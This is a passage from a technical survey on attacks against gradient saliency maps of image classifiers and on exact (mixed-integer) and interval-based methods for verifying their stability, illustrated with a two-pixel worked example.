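Brightening either pixel raises the second unit's slope. The gradient's first entry then shrinks by about 2.1 per unit of brightness, while the second grows in absolute value at about the same rate. The search follows these derivatives, brightening both pixels until it reaches the corner of the square at (0.75, 0.35).

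In the original network, the units' inputs at this corner are 1.15 and 0.1, so both units are on. The score is 1.15 − 2·0.1 = 0.95, and the label is still A. But the gradient is (0, −3), as it is everywhere in the "on, on" region, so the highlighted pixel has changed from pixel 1 to pixel 2. This image is a counterexample to top-1 stability for radius 0.15. Neither unit's input is close to zero, so the result doesn't depend on rounding or on the convention for border points.

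The test on the original network matters because the copy can show a violation that the original does not have. With β = 1, the copy's map at the unaltered image (0.6, 0.2) is about (0.56, 1.63), which wrongly highlights pixel 2. A very large β brings back the original problem. At β = 100, the rate of 2.1 drops to about 0.0000004, so a search whose steps are proportional to the derivative hardly moves. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, raise β from 10 to 100 during the search and report slightly better results.

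Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, avoid the copy by differentiating the logarithm of the class probability, whose gradient, unlike a logit's, varies inside a region. This is simpler, but the search is probably weaker. Wang and colleagues' formula for the second derivative of the loss contains only the probabilities and the logits' gradients at the current image, so it does not show which ReLU is about to switch. With two classes, the gradient of log P_A is P_B·∇s, whose direction is constant inside a region. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure only changes in direction, so on the two-pixel network their search would get stuck as the plain search does.

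### The first attacks on photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, the standard dataset with 1,000 classes. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. The predicted label stayed the same in every case, and the network's confidence barely changed. In one example, the brightest part of the saliency map moved from a trailer truck to the cloud above it.

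As a baseline, Ghorbani and colleagues also moved every pixel up or down by 8 levels at random. On average, less than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Exact top-1000 stability is therefore false for typical photographs at this radius, and no verifier could prove it. However, Kamath and colleagues consider this overlap measure too strict and argue that it makes random noise look like a strong attack. Ghorbani and colleagues' appendix supports this argument, since random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, while the optimised attacks did. A looser specification that tolerates small shifts would therefore be more likely to hold under random noise than under the attacks.

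Dombrowski and colleagues went further and reproduced a map of their choice. Their search minimises

‖h(x′) − h*‖² + γ·‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²,

where h(x′) is the altered image's map, h* is the target map and f is the vector of the network's outputs. For each of six explanation methods, including the vanilla gradient, they picked 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs at random, took the target map from one and altered the other. The network was VGG-16, a close relative of VGG19. Every altered image kept its label, the outputs typically changed by about 0.001, and the maps closely resembled their targets. In the paper's opening example, the map of an altered photograph spells out "this explanation was manipulated".

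Unlike Ghorbani and colleagues, they set no fixed limit on how much a pixel can change. Their loss has no term for the size of the change, and they judge afterwards that it is hardly visible. To use such an image against a claim about a box, one must measure its largest pixel change and check that it is within the box's limit.

### The argument from curvature

Dombrowski and colleagues also explain geometrically why the map can change so much while the output stays the same. All images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it at every point. If a short step along the surface turns the gradient sharply, the surface must bend sharply there.

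In the two-pixel network, the surface is a bent line. The images with score 1 lie on 2x1 − x2 = 1 up to the point (2/3, 1/3), where the second unit switches on, and on x2 = 1/3 beyond it. The gradient turns by about 63 degrees at this corner. The image (0.7, 1/3) lies just past the corner and inside the square of radius 0.15. Its score is 1, the same as at (0.6, 0.2), but its map is (0, 3), so even a rule that forbids any change in the score would not have kept the map from changing.

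For softplus networks, the argument gives a limit on the change. Let n(x) be the gradient divided by its length. If the gradient's length stays above some positive constant near the image p, then every nearby image q with the same score satisfies

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ β·C·d(p, q),

where C depends on the weights and d is the length of the shortest path from p to q along the surface. The path can be much longer than the straight line between the two images, so images that look alike may still have very different maps. As β grows, the softplus approaches a ReLU and the limit grows without bound, which matches the sharp corner in the example. The theorem therefore explains the attacks but guarantees nothing for a ReLU network; guaranteed limits need other methods.

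Wang and colleagues state a related result using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Within a distance δ, the map changes by at most about δ times the Hessian's largest eigenvalue in absolute value. The result relies on a first-order approximation and requires a twice-differentiable function, so it does not apply to a ReLU logit. The logit's Hessian is zero inside a region, which would imply that the map never changes, but (0.75, 0.35) is a counterexample.

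Since the limit shrinks with β, Dombrowski and colleagues suggest computing the map from a softplus copy of the classifier, with β around 1, and leaving the classifier unchanged. Attacks aimed directly at these smoothed maps were much less successful. But the smoothed map describes the copy, and for the two-pixel network at β = 1 it highlights the wrong pixel even without an attack.

### Attacks through the weights

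Someone who controls the network can change its weights instead of the images. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, continued training three ImageNet classifiers with an added loss term that favors misleading maps. One version of this term made the maps highlight the border of every image. Another swapped the maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in images containing both. The effect carried over to validation images not used in training, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

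The evidence is weaker for vanilla gradients than for the methods the researchers attacked directly, which were Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the score back through the layers using its own rules). The researchers found gradient maps too noisy to train against, so they mostly checked whether the effect carried over to gradients at a late layer. The frame attack carried over on 67% to 88% of images after training against relevance propagation. After training against Grad-CAM, it carried over on 92% of images for one network and on none for the other two. In a separate test, the researchers did train against the pixel gradient, but the network lost about 10% of its top-5 accuracy before maps averaged over noisy copies of the image looked convincingly wrong.

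*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves that for any classifier, one can construct another that behaves the same on the data but has arbitrarily manipulated maps. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) describes networks that learn to produce class activation maps that highlight image borders, while keeping their accuracy. Its defence compares the chosen class's logit with the average logit of the other classes, which is similar to taking the difference of two logits.

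A proof of stability can hold for a network that has been changed to produce misleading maps, although such a network is not a counterexample to a claim about the original one. For example, if the changed network's map highlights the frame of every picture, the map may be perfectly stable, and a verifier could correctly prove that it is. Checking a containment claim would expose this change, but backdoors are harder to detect. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey, describes networks whose maps change only when the image contains a certain trigger pattern. A search in a small box around ordinary images would probably never find the trigger.

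### Attacks and defences in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks need less access to the network. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, use only its predictions and maps, and alter the image in a single step. They find the second most likely class, take an image that the network confidently assigns to that class, and blend that image's most salient pixels faintly into the original. Since this never differentiates the map, it needs no softplus copy. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, a blend of weight α changes no pixel by more than α. Their smallest α, 0.03, therefore changes each pixel by at most about 8 levels out of 255. On ImageNet, with ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, the blend changed the maps significantly more than Gaussian noise at the same α. However, they measure the total change in the map, which doesn't show how often the map's brightest pixels moved.

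Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, use an attack to redirect the heatmaps of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On ImageNet, the top regions before and after the attack shared only 45% to 55% of their combined area, while class probabilities changed by at most 0.004. The heatmaps are computed by comparing image patches with a piece of text, without using an input gradient. The result therefore shows that the problem extends beyond saliency maps, but it provides little evidence about the vanilla gradient.

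Most defences try to reduce curvature during training. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that weight decay, softplus units and a penalty on the Hessian each made maps harder to manipulate. Chen and colleagues instead train for a wide gap between the top-ranked pixels and the rest. Mehrpanah and colleagues report that a higher learning rate can be enough. They measure the distance between the original and attacked maps after scaling both to length 1, so the largest possible value is 2. For a ResNet50 trained on ten ImageNet classes, the higher learning rate reduced the average distance from 0.61 to 0.10 and raised accuracy from 77% to 83%. Robustness figures should be read alongside accuracy, because replacing the ReLUs with softplus after training reduced the distance to 0.00 but left accuracy at 10%, no better than guessing.

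Training a network to keep its labels under attack protects the map less reliably. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that it made vanilla gradient maps sparser and steadier under random noise. But on all three of their datasets, it worsened a measure that compares the change in the map with the change in the logits. On small pictures of clothing, the measure rose from 11.0 to 13.1, and blurring an intermediate layer during training lowered it to 11.8. Kamath and colleagues report that the benefit of training against attacks disappears for the map on larger datasets.

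None of these defences comes with a proof for the finished network. The 0.10 that Mehrpanah and colleagues report is an average of the largest changes their search found. That search gets no information about nearby borders between regions, so a better one might find a much larger change on some of those images.

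## Encoding the gradient exactly for a solver

When a search fails to refute a claim, one can try to settle it by encoding every image in the region and its map as constraints and having a solver look for a violation. The constraints usually form a mixed-integer linear program, which is a set of linear inequalities over variables, some of which can only be 0 or 1. Tools for verifying labels already encoded the forward pass this way, and *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) added the backward pass. The encoding is exact because a ReLU network has only finitely many gradients, one for each activation pattern.

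### The constraints, step by step

Let q be the input of one ReLU, and let l and h be the lower and upper limits that bound propagation gives for q over the region. If they leave the unit's state open, introduce a binary variable a, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and require

l·(1 − a) ≤ q ≤ h·a.

Setting a = 1 gives 0 ≤ q ≤ h, and setting a = 0 gives l ≤ q ≤ 0. Constraints like these are called big-M constraints, because l and h must be large enough in absolute value to allow every value q can take.

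In the backward pass, a derivative v arrives at each unit from the layer above, and the unit passes on u = a·v. In the last hidden layer v is a fixed weight, so u is already linear in a. In earlier layers v is a variable too, and linear programs do not allow products of variables. But a can only be 0 or 1, so if L ≤ v ≤ U, four linear inequalities replace the product exactly:

u ≤ U·a and u ≥ L·a

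u ≤ v − L·(1 − a) and u ≥ v − U·(1 − a).

When a = 1, the second line forces u = v and the first adds nothing. When a = 0, the first line forces u = 0 and the second holds automatically. The forward pass uses the same inequalities, since a ReLU's output is a·q. The steps between layers only multiply by fixed weights, so they are linear equations. The last multiplication gives the gradient entry g_i for each pixel i.

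Small errors in these constraints can make a verifier unsound. The appendix of Jordan and Dimakis's paper prints a version that allows only q ≥ 0 when a = 1 and q ≤ −1 when a = 0. That would be correct if q were a whole number, but for real numbers it removes every image at which some undecided unit has an input between −1 and 0. In the two-pixel network it would remove (0.6, 0.2), where the second unit receives −0.2, and the solver could "prove" false claims about the images around it. This may be a misprint. The version above, which *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* also uses, does not remove these images.

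The solver also needs the negated property. An upper limit on an absolute value, |g_i| ≤ m, is the pair −m ≤ g_i ≤ m. A lower limit, |g_j| ≥ m, means that either g_j ≥ m or −g_j ≥ m, and encoding this choice requires another binary variable. For threshold containment, the solver only needs to find the largest and smallest possible g_j for each background pixel.

Top-k stability fails if some pixel i from the original top k and some pixel j outside it have |g_i| ≤ |g_j|. A single run can cover all such pairs if the solver also chooses the pair and a level m between the two values:

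|g_i| ≤ m + M·(1 − c_i) for each i in the original top k,

g_j ≥ m − M·(1 − d_j) and −g_j ≥ m − M·(1 − e_j) for each j outside it.

Here c_i, d_j and e_j are binary, exactly one c_i equals 1, and exactly one of all the d_j and e_j equals 1. M is twice the largest possible absolute gradient. For the top 50 pixels of a 28-by-28 image, this adds 50 + 2·734 = 1,518 binary variables. If the constraints have no solution, the top 50 pixels are the same throughout the region.

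### The two-pixel network

Over the whole square, the first unit's input lies between −1 and 2 and the second's between −1 and 1, so the constraints are

−(1 − a1) ≤ 2x1 − x2 ≤ 2a1

−(1 − a2) ≤ x1 + x2 − 1 ≤ a2.

There is only one hidden layer, so the gradient contains no products of variables:

g = a1·(2, −1) − 2·a2·(1, 1) = (2a1 − 2a2, −a1 − 2a2).

Consider the claim that |g1| + |g2| is at most 4 for every image. Its negation is that some image has a sum above 4. The sum is 0 with both units off, 2 + 1 = 3 with only the first on, 2 + 2 = 4 with only the second on, and 0 + 3 = 3 with both on. No pattern exceeds 4, so the claim is true. The bound cannot be lowered, because the image (0.2, 0.9) turns on only the second unit and so reaches 4. The bound also implies that changing every pixel by at most ε changes the score by at most 4ε.

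Bounding the two entries separately would give |g1| ≤ 2 and |g2| ≤ 3, so the bound on the sum would be 5. The exact encoding gives a tighter bound because both entries depend on the same a1 and a2, and no single pattern of a1 and a2 brings both entries to their limits.

Within 0.15 of (0.6, 0.2), the first unit is always on, so a1 = 1. Violating top-1 stability requires 2 − 2a2 ≤ 1 + 2a2, which is false for a2 = 0 and true for a2 = 1. The solver therefore searches the square for an image with x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and can return (0.75, 0.35), the corner that the search on the softplus copy also reached. Within 0.05, the second unit's input is at most −0.1, so a2 = 0 and the bounds alone prove top-1 stability.

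Adding another ReLU after the score, with its own variable a3, would multiply the whole gradient by a3. The derivative arriving at the second unit would then be v = −2·a3, which lies between L = −2 and U = 0. The four inequalities would become u ≤ 0, u ≥ −2·a2, u ≤ v + 2·(1 − a2) and u ≥ v, which together force u = a2·v.

### Points on a border

At q = 0 the big-M constraints allow both a = 0 and a = 1. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* defines the variable as 1 there, but its constraints also allow both values. A proof under these constraints therefore holds whether the software sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0 or 1. However, the solver may report a violation that the software would never display. For example, with a radius of exactly 0.1, the square around (0.6, 0.2) touches the line x1 + x2 = 1 at the single point (0.7, 0.3). The solver can set a2 = 1 there and report that pixel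 2 has overtaken pixel 1. PyTorch gives the ReLU a slope of 0 at zero, so its map at this point is (2, 1) and the claim is true of PyTorch's maps.

Encoding PyTorch's convention directly would require a strict inequality, q > 0 whenever a = 1, which linear programs don't allow. But the solver can look for the violation that makes the smallest input of any switched-on unit as large as possible. If this maximum is zero, every violation depends on switching on a unit that PyTorch counts as off. In the example, x1 + x2 − 1 cannot exceed zero, so no violation occurs under PyTorch's convention.

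Allowing both values can also produce gradients that occur nowhere nearby. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x. Its derivative is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch returns 2 at zero, and choosing 0 or 1 freely for each ReLU's slope gives 0, 1 or 2. They prove that this cannot happen in a network in "general position", which roughly means that each additional border through a point lowers the dimension of the crossing by one, as with randomly placed planes. For such networks, the chain rule with free choices returns exactly the generalised gradient, meaning the limits of nearby gradients and all weighted averages of these.

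Almost all choices of weights satisfy the condition, but networks without bias terms can violate it. Every first-layer border in such a network passes through the all-black image, so the condition fails whenever there are more first-layer units than pixels. Verification research sometimes uses these networks. A proof that allows both values still covers them, but a violation reported at such a point needs checking.

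### Pooling, softmax and smooth units

Max-pooling passes on the largest of a small group of values, usually four, and sends the derivative back only to that value. It can be encoded with one binary variable per value, exactly one of which is 1, and constraints that allow a value's variable to be 1 only if no other value is larger. The derivative sent to each value is then its binary variable times v, a product the four inequalities can encode. Alternatively, one can rewrite the maximum of p and r as r + ReLU(p − r). Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, note that a ReLU layer of at most three times the width can replace a layer of pairwise maxima. This preserves the output but can change the displayed gradient, because the replacement carries r through the ReLU layer as ReLU(r) − ReLU(−r), and at r = 0 PyTorch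 gives that expression a derivative of 0 instead of 1.

A softmax probability has no exact linear encoding, because its gradient multiplies the logits' gradients by exponentials. Some claims carry over from logit differences all the same. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the formula for the probability's gradient is equivalent to

∇P_c = P_c · Σ_k P_k · ∇(S_c − S_k).

If brightening pixel i never lowers any of the differences S_c − S_k, it never lowers P_c. Because P_c·(1 − P_c) is at most 1/4, the entry for pixel i in the probability map is at most a quarter of the largest entry for that pixel among the difference maps. A threshold proof for all the differences therefore gives a threshold proof for the probability. With more than two classes, rankings may not carry over, since entries of opposite sign can cancel in the sum. Jordan and Dimakis also show how to make the combination of logits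 a solver variable, like the image, so one run could cover all 999 other classes.

For smooth activations such as softplus, *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* divides the range of a unit's input into intervals, assigns each a binary variable, and replaces the slope on each interval with its smallest or largest value. For softplus with β = 1, the slope ranges from 0.50 to 0.73 for inputs between 0 and 1. The resulting bounds are sound but no longer exact, and tightening them requires more intervals and therefore more binary variables.

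### Exact Lipschitz constants and monotonicity

Jordan and Dimakis built their encoding to compute a network's local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio between the change in the score and the change in the image within a region. If the change in the image is measured by the largest change in any pixel, the constant equals the largest value of Σ|g_i| in the region, which is 4 for the two-pixel network. If it is measured by the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes, the constant equals the largest |g_i|, which is the greatest brightness any pixel of the map can reach. Their program, LipMIP, was the first to compute either constant exactly for ReLU networks.

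They tested it on networks with three hidden layers of 20 units, trained to tell handwritten ones from sevens, over boxes of radius 0.1:

| Method | Result | Average time | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 sampled gradients | lower limit | 0.33 s | −42% |
| LipMIP | exact | 69 s | 0 |
| LipMIP with a anywhere from 0 to 1 | upper limit | 0.23 s | +39% |
| FastLip (interval bounds) | upper limit | 0.002 s | +63% |

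The first row shows that random testing can be misleading, since the largest value found across a thousand random images was more than two fifths below the true maximum. The third row drops the requirement that a be a whole number, which leaves an ordinary linear program. This worked tolerably well on digits, but on a synthetic dataset with ten inputs, it overestimated the constant by 362% over the whole input range. Exact values also showed that, contrary to expectation, penalising the squares of the weights on a two-dimensional toy problem made the constant larger than using no penalty. Training on attacked inputs kept it lowest.

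Later work has mostly tried to find the same number with less computation. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, compute an upper bound with semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, and then test whether the bound is exact. This is too slow for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first build a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) allows quadratic constraints and gives conditions under which its lower and upper bounds meet.

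To verify monotonicity, *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* minimises ∂f/∂x_i over the whole input domain and checks that the minimum is at least zero. The authors used data on criminal defendants, whose predicted risk of reoffending should not fall as their number of earlier convictions rises. With 100 hidden units in one layer, verification took less than 4 seconds on a 48-core machine. They alternated training and verification, raising the penalty on negative gradients until the network passed.

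A quicker test multiplies the weights along every path from the input to the output. If no product is negative, the network is monotone and needs no solver. For pixel 2 of the two-pixel network, both products are negative (−1 and −2), so the gradient is never positive and the test is enough. For pixel 1 they are 2 and −2, so the solver is needed. In one of the paper's verified networks, 42,972 of 100,000 paths were negative, so the quick test would have failed. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) avoids the check by making every weight non-negative in its monotone networks. That suits a risk score better than an image classifier, where nobody expects each pixel to push the score in one fixed direction.

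### How the cost grows

The encoding needs one binary variable for each ReLU whose state the bounds do not determine, plus those for pooling and for the property. Multiplying out the whole gradient would make the encoding much larger, because it creates a separate product for every path through the network. Three hidden layers of 20 units each have 60 ReLUs but 20³ = 8,000 paths. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* calls this approach impractical and instead splits a deep network into pairs of layers, proving that each pair is monotone. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a monotone network can contain a pair that is not monotone. LipMIP applies the four inequalities layer by layer, so it needs 60 binary variables for a network of this size.

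The number of possible on/off combinations doubles with each undecided ReLU. VGG-16, one of the classifiers whose saliency maps researchers have manipulated, has about 13.5 million ReLUs, and Jordan and Dimakis do not expect their method to scale to networks that large. A solver that runs out of time still returns a valid bound, which may be enough. For example, if the claim is that a gradient entry stays below 5, an upper bound of 4.7 proves it.

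Theory suggests that no better algorithm will remove this obstacle for all networks. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that checking monotonicity in ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, a result that also appears in earlier work on checking rules extracted from networks. A counterexample is therefore easy to check, as with label robustness, but no known method always finds one or rules one out quickly. The counterexample can be an activation pattern. Multiplying the weight matrices gives the pattern's gradient, and a linear program decides whether any image in the region has that pattern. The same check works for containment and top-k stability.

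Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard. Jordan and Dimakis prove that, under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic puzzles, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate within a factor of nearly N, where N is the size of the network's description. Froese and colleagues consider networks with few inputs. Listing all activation regions takes time on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) for ℓ layers of at most n units and d inputs, and under the same hypothesis no method is essentially faster in the worst case. Small problems can still be feasible. If only two pixels vary and the network has one hidden layer of 300 units, there are at most 45,151 regions, compared with 2^300 conceivable activation patterns.

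Claims about changed weights are even harder to verify. The network then multiplies unknowns by unknowns, whereas each weight is a known constant when the image varies. Wurm shows that verification with varying weights is as hard as solving general systems of polynomial equations and inequalities, even without ReLUs. His theorem concerns outputs, but a gradient is also a product of weight matrices, so exactly proving model-robustness, as Wicker and colleagues define it, is probably hard for the same reason.

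### The gradient that the software computes

All these proofs concern the derivative of a mathematical function, but an analyst sees the output of a program, which may compute something else. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, address part of this gap by writing neural networks in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They prove that if the derivative rule for each basic operation is correct, back-propagation through any network built from those operations returns the true derivative. For a ReLU at zero, the theorem needs extra conditions.

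The theorem assumes real numbers and does not cover the fast GPU code that people normally run. George and colleagues treat that code as an outside component that has to match the formal definition. They also provide an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic inside Lean, but in one experiment with a neural controller, a step that took about 0.015 seconds in Python took about 1,212 seconds in this model. Exporting a network can also change what it computes, which is a risk because verifiers usually read an exported copy.

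Programmers sometimes change the gradient on purpose. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) adds a fixed rule inspired by the Game of Life to image classifiers. In the paper's convolutional network, the first layer that applies this rule rescales each image by its own median and contrast. The backward pass treats both as constants, although they depend on the pixels. For this rule on its own, the true derivative along one random direction was −2.86, while the code's gradient gave −1.49. Along the direction that only raises the contrast, the true derivative was 0, while the code gave −9.0.

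In the trained classifiers, the displayed map typically differed from the exact one by 48% to 75% of its length, depending on the dataset. The order of the pixels barely changed, with a typical rank correlation of 0.95 to 0.97. A verifier that derived the gradient from the forward pass would prove its thresholds for the exact map rather than the displayed one. Nudging the image and measuring the change in the score takes little computation and can detect such a mismatch, but it can mislead near a border. On these images many positions tied for the median, so even the exact gradient did not match the measured change along a random direction.

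### Rounding

Rounding can also invalidate a correctly proved guarantee. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studies a label certifier with a machine-checked correctness proof that assumes the network computes with real numbers. It reports false certificates on all three ordinary models tested, but only for input changes of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002, and reports none at the usual radii.

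He then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to the input of each unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect at the output. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers obscured the small differences between classes. Accuracy stayed at 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the usual radius. For 24 of those certified images, however, Murray found a nearby image with a different label. For a similarly altered classifier of small colour photographs, 370 certificates were false, or 7.9%. Whoever supplies the weights can therefore cause the program to issue false certificates.

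His remedy is to compute how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the region and to demand that much extra margin. A similar idea would work for maps. If rounding can shift a unit's input by at most r, the encoding should accept both states whenever q lies between −r and r:

l·(1 − a) − r·a ≤ q ≤ h·a + r·(1 − a).

The proof then covers every pattern that rounding could produce, although the backward pass's arithmetic needs its own margin. In the two-pixel network with r = 0.000001, top-1 stability around (0.6, 0.2) would hold for radii below 0.0999995 instead of 0.1. A deep network has many more units close to zero, so the radius could shrink much more. Modelling the arithmetic bit by bit would avoid the margin, but Wurm cites a proof that this makes verification PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder than co-NP.

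The verifier itself rounds numbers. Mixed-integer solvers commonly accept a value such as 0.00001 as zero. If h is 1,000, the constraint q ≤ h·a then lets a unit count as off while its input is 0.01, so loose bounds can undermine a proof as well as slow it down. Bugs in the verifier can also invalidate a proof. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes how Tobler and colleagues formally verified a certifier for labels and found exploitable errors in the original implementation. In one demonstration, that implementation certified 98.42% of the test digits as robust at a radius where attacks succeeded on an even larger share.

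## Bounding the map with intervals

The exact encoding took more than a minute for networks with 60 ReLUs, and photograph classifiers have millions of them. Wicker and colleagues gave up exactness for speed. Their method computes a lower and an upper limit for every entry of the gradient, valid for every image in the region, with about as much computation as four forward passes. The limits are often wider than necessary but never too narrow, so the method is sound but incomplete.

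### The two passes

The forward pass starts from the box of images, in which every pixel has a centre value and may move by up to ε. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns an interval with centre c and radius r into one with

centre W·c + b and radius |W|·r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the ends of the new interval. Repeating these two steps gives a range for the input of every unit in the network.

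These ranges determine the slopes for the backward pass. A unit whose lower limit is positive has slope 1, and one whose upper limit is negative has slope 0. Any other unit gets the interval from 0 to 1, which also covers an input of exactly zero, where the slope is set to either 0 or 1 by convention.

The backward pass starts with the weights of the last layer and works down to the pixels. At each ReLU, a derivative between L and U is multiplied by a slope between p and q. The method computes the products Lp, Lq, Up and Uq, and takes the smallest as the new lower limit and the largest as the new upper limit. (The paper's printed formulas swap these two.) At each linear layer, the method applies the centre-and-radius rule again. This gives limits L_i ≤ g_i ≤ U_i for each pixel i, which together form a box that contains every map the region can produce.

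If the map differentiates a loss, the backward pass has to start from an interval too. For the standard classification loss, the derivative with respect to a logit is that class's softmax probability, minus 1 if the class is correct. Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024), in *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, bound each probability by setting that class's logit to one end of its range and the other logits to the opposite end of theirs. This makes softmax easy to handle with intervals, even though it has no exact linear encoding. Their paper uses the two passes to bound gradients with respect to the weights, then uses those bounds to bound how far a few people's data could change a trained network.

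### Multiplying two uncertain matrices

A claim about changed weights makes both factors of each product uncertain. For this case, Wicker and colleagues use a lemma about two matrices A and B with centres A_c and B_c and radii A_r and B_r. Every possible product AB lies, entry by entry, within

A_c·B_c ± (|A_c|·B_r + A_r·|B_c| + A_r·B_r).

To prove this, we write A as A_c + a and B as B_c + b, multiply out, and replace each term that contains a or b with the largest absolute value it can take.

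In the two-pixel network at (0.6, 0.2), the first gradient entry ranges from 1.62 to 2.42 when every weight and bias varies by up to 10%. This entry is the product of a number between 0.9 and 1.1 and a number between 1.8 and 2.2. The lemma gives 2 ± (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.02), or 1.58 to 2.42, so its lower limit is slightly loose. Wicker and colleagues state in an appendix that the lemma is exact except when one interval is centred on zero and the other is not. This example contradicts that, since neither interval is centred on zero, and for single numbers the lemma is exact in the excepted case. Taking the smallest and largest of the four endpoint products would give the exact range, but Wicker and colleagues prefer the lemma because it is easier to differentiate during training.

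### From the box to a proof

To rule out a targeted attack, it is enough to check the point in the box closest to the attacker's map v. At each pixel, this point equals v_i if v_i lies between L_i and U_i, and the nearer limit otherwise. If its mean squared error from v exceeds the threshold τ, no image in the region has a map within τ of v. To rule out an untargeted attack, it is enough to check the point in the box farthest from the original map, which takes the farther limit at each pixel. If that point is within τ of the original map, so is every map in the region.

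The box also proves threshold containment if |L_j| and |U_j| are at most t for every background pixel j. It proves top-k stability if the smallest absolute value in each highlighted pixel's interval is larger than the largest absolute value in every non-highlighted pixel's interval.

A failed check does not prove that the network violates the property, because the box usually contains maps that no image produces. The map that fails the check may be one of these, and the method does not supply an image that produces it. The result is then "unknown", and one has to search for a counterexample with an adversarial attack, use tighter bounds or try a smaller region.

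### The two-pixel network

Around (0.6, 0.2), the first unit's input ranges over 1 ± 3ε and the second's over −0.2 ± 2ε. For any ε below 0.1, the first unit is always on and the second is always off. Both slopes are then single numbers, so the box shrinks to the point (2, −1), which proves that the map is constant.

At ε = 0.15, the second unit's input lies between −0.5 and 0.1, so its slope can be anything from 0 to 1. The derivatives leaving the two ReLUs are 1 and [−2, 0]. Multiplying by the first-layer weights gives

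g1 = 2·1 + 1·[−2, 0] = [0, 2]

g2 = −1·1 + 1·[−2, 0] = [−3, −1].

The check for top-1 stability fails, and the property is in fact false, as the image (0.75, 0.35) showed. But the same box also produces false alarms. The only signed maps in this square are (2, −1) and (0, −3), and both have a mean squared error of 2 from the target (0, −1). The check still fails for every τ, because the target itself lies in the box. For the target (1, 0), the nearest point in the box is (1, −1), with an error of 0.5, so the method proves the claim for any τ below 0.5.

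Over the whole range of images, the box is [−2, 2] for g1 and [−3, 0] for g2. This box gives the loose limit of 5 on |g1| + |g2| instead of the exact 4, because it doesn't record that both entries depend on the same two units. In a deeper network, the intervals lose this information at every layer. Two derivatives may depend on the same ReLU in opposite ways and partly cancel, but interval arithmetic adds their radii at the next layer as if they varied independently.

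### Training a network that intervals can certify

Since every step of the calculation is differentiable almost everywhere, a network can learn to keep its own box small. Wicker and colleagues add the total width of the box to the training loss:

loss + α·Σ_i (U_i − L_i).

The constant α sets the weight of the penalty, and a training radius ε_t sets the size of the region over which the method computes the box. The penalty is zero only when the gradient is provably constant throughout the region, so it pushes the network towards being linear around each training image. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, a strong enough penalty turned the classifier's curved boundary into a straight line.

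The experiments cover six datasets: two tables of personal data on income and credit, the MNIST handwritten digits, and small medical images of skin lesions, chest X-rays and blood cells. Wicker and colleagues present their certificates as the first for the robustness of explanations in general neural networks. For the digits, they trained a small convolutional network and a fully connected network with two hidden layers (128 units wide in the main text, 256 in an appendix). The targets were the twenty maps with a bright block near a corner, and an attack succeeded if its mean squared error was at most 0.04.

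The fully connected digit networks trained with the penalty passed this test at ε = 1, which covers every possible image, though a much brighter copy of the target does not count as a successful attack under the threshold. Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points for each 0.01 (roughly two and a half of the 255 brightness levels) added to the training radius.

On the medical images, the researchers trained with a radius of 0.01 and tested with 0.025. They also let the weights vary by 1% in training and 2.5% in testing. Accuracy fell by about 5% on the skin lesions (DermaMNIST), 3% on the X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) and 20% on the blood cells (BloodMNIST). The share of blood cell images certified against input changes rose from 0% to 73%.

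Normally trained networks received almost no certificates on any of the medical datasets. On the X-rays, however, the normal network resisted most attacks. The experiment does not show whether the property held for many of these images but the intervals were too wide to prove it, or whether a better attack would have succeeded.

The width of the box depends heavily on training. The normal network's intervals had an average width of about 10.2 over 100 X-rays. Training the network to keep its labels provably stable reduced this to 0.026, and Wicker and colleagues report a further gap of two orders of magnitude between that kind of training and their own. A method that fails on an existing network may therefore work on a replacement trained for the purpose, but the proof would not apply to the original.

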